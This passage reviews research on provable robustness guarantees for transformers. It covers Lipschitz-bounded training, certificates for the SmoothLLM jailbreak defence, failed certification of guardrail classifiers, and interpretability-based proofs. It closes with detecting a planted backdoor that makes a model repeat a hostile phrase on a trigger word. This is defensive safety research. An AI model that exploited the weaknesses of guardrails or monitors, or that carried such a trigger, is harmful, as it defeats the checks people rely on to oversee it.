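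For example, in a sequence of three one-dimensional tokens, −s, 0 and s, the middle token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If it moves slightly towards s, it gives more weight to s and less to −s, and the output changes (2s² + 1)/3 times as fast as the token does. This factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations, limits such values, but it has no useful global bound either. Brau and colleagues point out that its gain grows without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

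Proofs about attention are possible if they cover only a limited set of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) enclose all the altered inputs in a geometric set, then compute a second set that contains everything the transformer blocks can produce from the first. They can then certify, for example, that the same tokens receive the most attention for every input in the original set. That would extend an observation about a circuit from one input to its neighbourhood, but it does not show that the circuit causes unsafe behaviour.

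Text creates a separate difficulty because words cannot change by small continuous amounts. Brau and colleagues instead measure distance by the number of edits, and describe a method that certifies text classifiers with a single run of the network. But even a few edits can change the meaning, as when changing one letter turns "now" into "not". *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds that the right distance depends on the task. Replacing "I am happy" with "I am sad" should change the output of a sentiment classifier but not the output of a sentence-structure classifier.

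SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its original certificate relied on the assumption that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates instead decline gradually, and allowed for a small probability that an attack still succeeds after k changes. This assumption is more realistic, but the certificate now depends on measurements of known attacks, and a new attack could still work after more changes.

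The most basic obstacle is that a harmful request need not lie near a harmless one. An attacker can write an entirely new prompt, which a certificate around some other prompt does not cover. A useful guarantee would have to cover the harmful requests, but nobody can list them all or describe them with a simple formula.

### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how much performance a transformer loses if it has to satisfy a global bound. They made three main changes:

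1. They removed layer normalisation and limited the norms of all weight matrices after every training step.
2. They divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d, which keeps attention's Lipschitz constant at 1 as long as its inputs have size at most 1.
3. An ordinary residual connection adds a block's output to its input, which can double the bound at every layer. With N layers, they used (N − 1)/N of the input and 1/N of the block's output, so the bound stays at 1 if the block's own bound is 1.

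The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16, four times the training data | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

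The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate, but it is probably a poor measure of the model's actual sensitivity. The model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so it operates far from the worst case. The bound is so large because the second and third changes limit it only while activations and weights have size at most 1, and the researchers could not get good performance under that restriction.

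Even the bound of 10 certifies little about text. In the norm used for this bound, each word's vector has size at most 1, and two unrelated vectors of size 1 are about 1.4 apart. The bound therefore allows a one-word swap to move the model's output scores by up to 14. This rules out almost nothing, because the model computes those scores by multiplying activations of size at most 1 by 8.

Results were better at a very small scale. On Shakespeare's text, a model with a bound below 2 reached a lower loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

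### Certificates in representation space

Sun and colleagues measure distance between hidden activations, which avoids having to define distance between texts. They compare each example with others from the data, dividing the difference in the model's loss by the distance between the two examples' activations at a chosen layer. The average of these ratios is the example's volatility. A model has knowledge continuity if the average volatility over the data is small. They prove that a small average volatility limits the probability that a small change in the activations changes the loss by a large amount.

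The guarantee concerns typical examples. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage because some strange inputs have no correct answer, but it is a weakness for security. If 999 examples have a volatility of 0.01 and one has a volatility of 90, the average is only about 0.1, but an attacker will look for the high-volatility example. A small edit to a text can also move the activations a long way, and the theorem does not limit that movement.

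Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to certify guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the final activations for 10,000 toxic texts. They drew boxes around these points and checked whether the classifier flags every point in each box. Because the last step is linear, they only had to check the corner that takes the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative.

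Every configuration failed for all three classifiers. These failures add less to ordinary testing than they seem to, because some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes were already misclassified, with scores as low as 0.002, and any box that contains a misclassified example has to fail. Success would not have meant much for the largest model, since its single box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts.

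They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the activations and calculated how much of the probability the classifier flags: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage to 100%, but in testing, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 63%. The coverage percentages describe random draws from a fitted distribution, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. The certificates also cover only the last layer, and some points in a box may not correspond to any text.

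### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee about correctness over all inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By examining the weights, they found that the networks attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy with less computation than running the networks on every input.

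| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Interference directly affects these proofs. The networks store 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, so the numbers' directions must overlap. One table in the proof lists how strongly attending to each number raises the score of every number. Its diagonal entries represent correct copying, and its off-diagonal entries are interference. Gross and colleagues had to compute this table in full because they could not bound it with less computation.

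Small unexplained parts of the weights weakened the bounds. A single pattern explains almost all of the table of attention scores; its strength is about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next one. But the table is a product of several matrices. Simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the leftovers combine in the worst way made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. The product of layer norms overstates a network's Lipschitz constant for the same reason.

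*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extends the idea to a language model with 33 million parameters. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. Let e_l be a bound on the error of this description at layer l, and K_l the layer's Lipschitz constant. The proof uses the inequality

e_l ≤ K_l · e_(l−1) + new error at layer l

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features that affect the same neuron. The proof treats the strongest feature at each neuron as the signal and all the others as error.

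This is the closest published connection between interference and a Lipschitz bound, since both appear in one valid inequality. If each of ten layers adds an error of 0.1 and has a Lipschitz constant of K = 2, the bound on the final error is 102. With K = 1, the bound is 1, and halving the interactions can then reduce it substantially. In the actual language model, the bounds were informative only within a single layer.

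Two features can interact even when their directions are perpendicular, if one neuron takes input from both. Cosine similarity, which measures overlap between directions, mostly identified near-duplicates, while the study's own measure also found pairs with unrelated meanings.

The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. The strongest feature's average share of the activity at a neuron rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% higher reconstruction loss. The penalty changes the crosscoders' description of the language model, not the model itself, so it might make a proof shorter or tighter but cannot make the model more robust.

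They also applied their measure to a model with a planted backdoor that makes it repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger word appears. Features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger and on some of the hostile tokens, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of the backdoor. A monitor might be able to use this signal, but the test involved one known backdoor in a small model, and the researchers did not prove that every backdoor would produce it.
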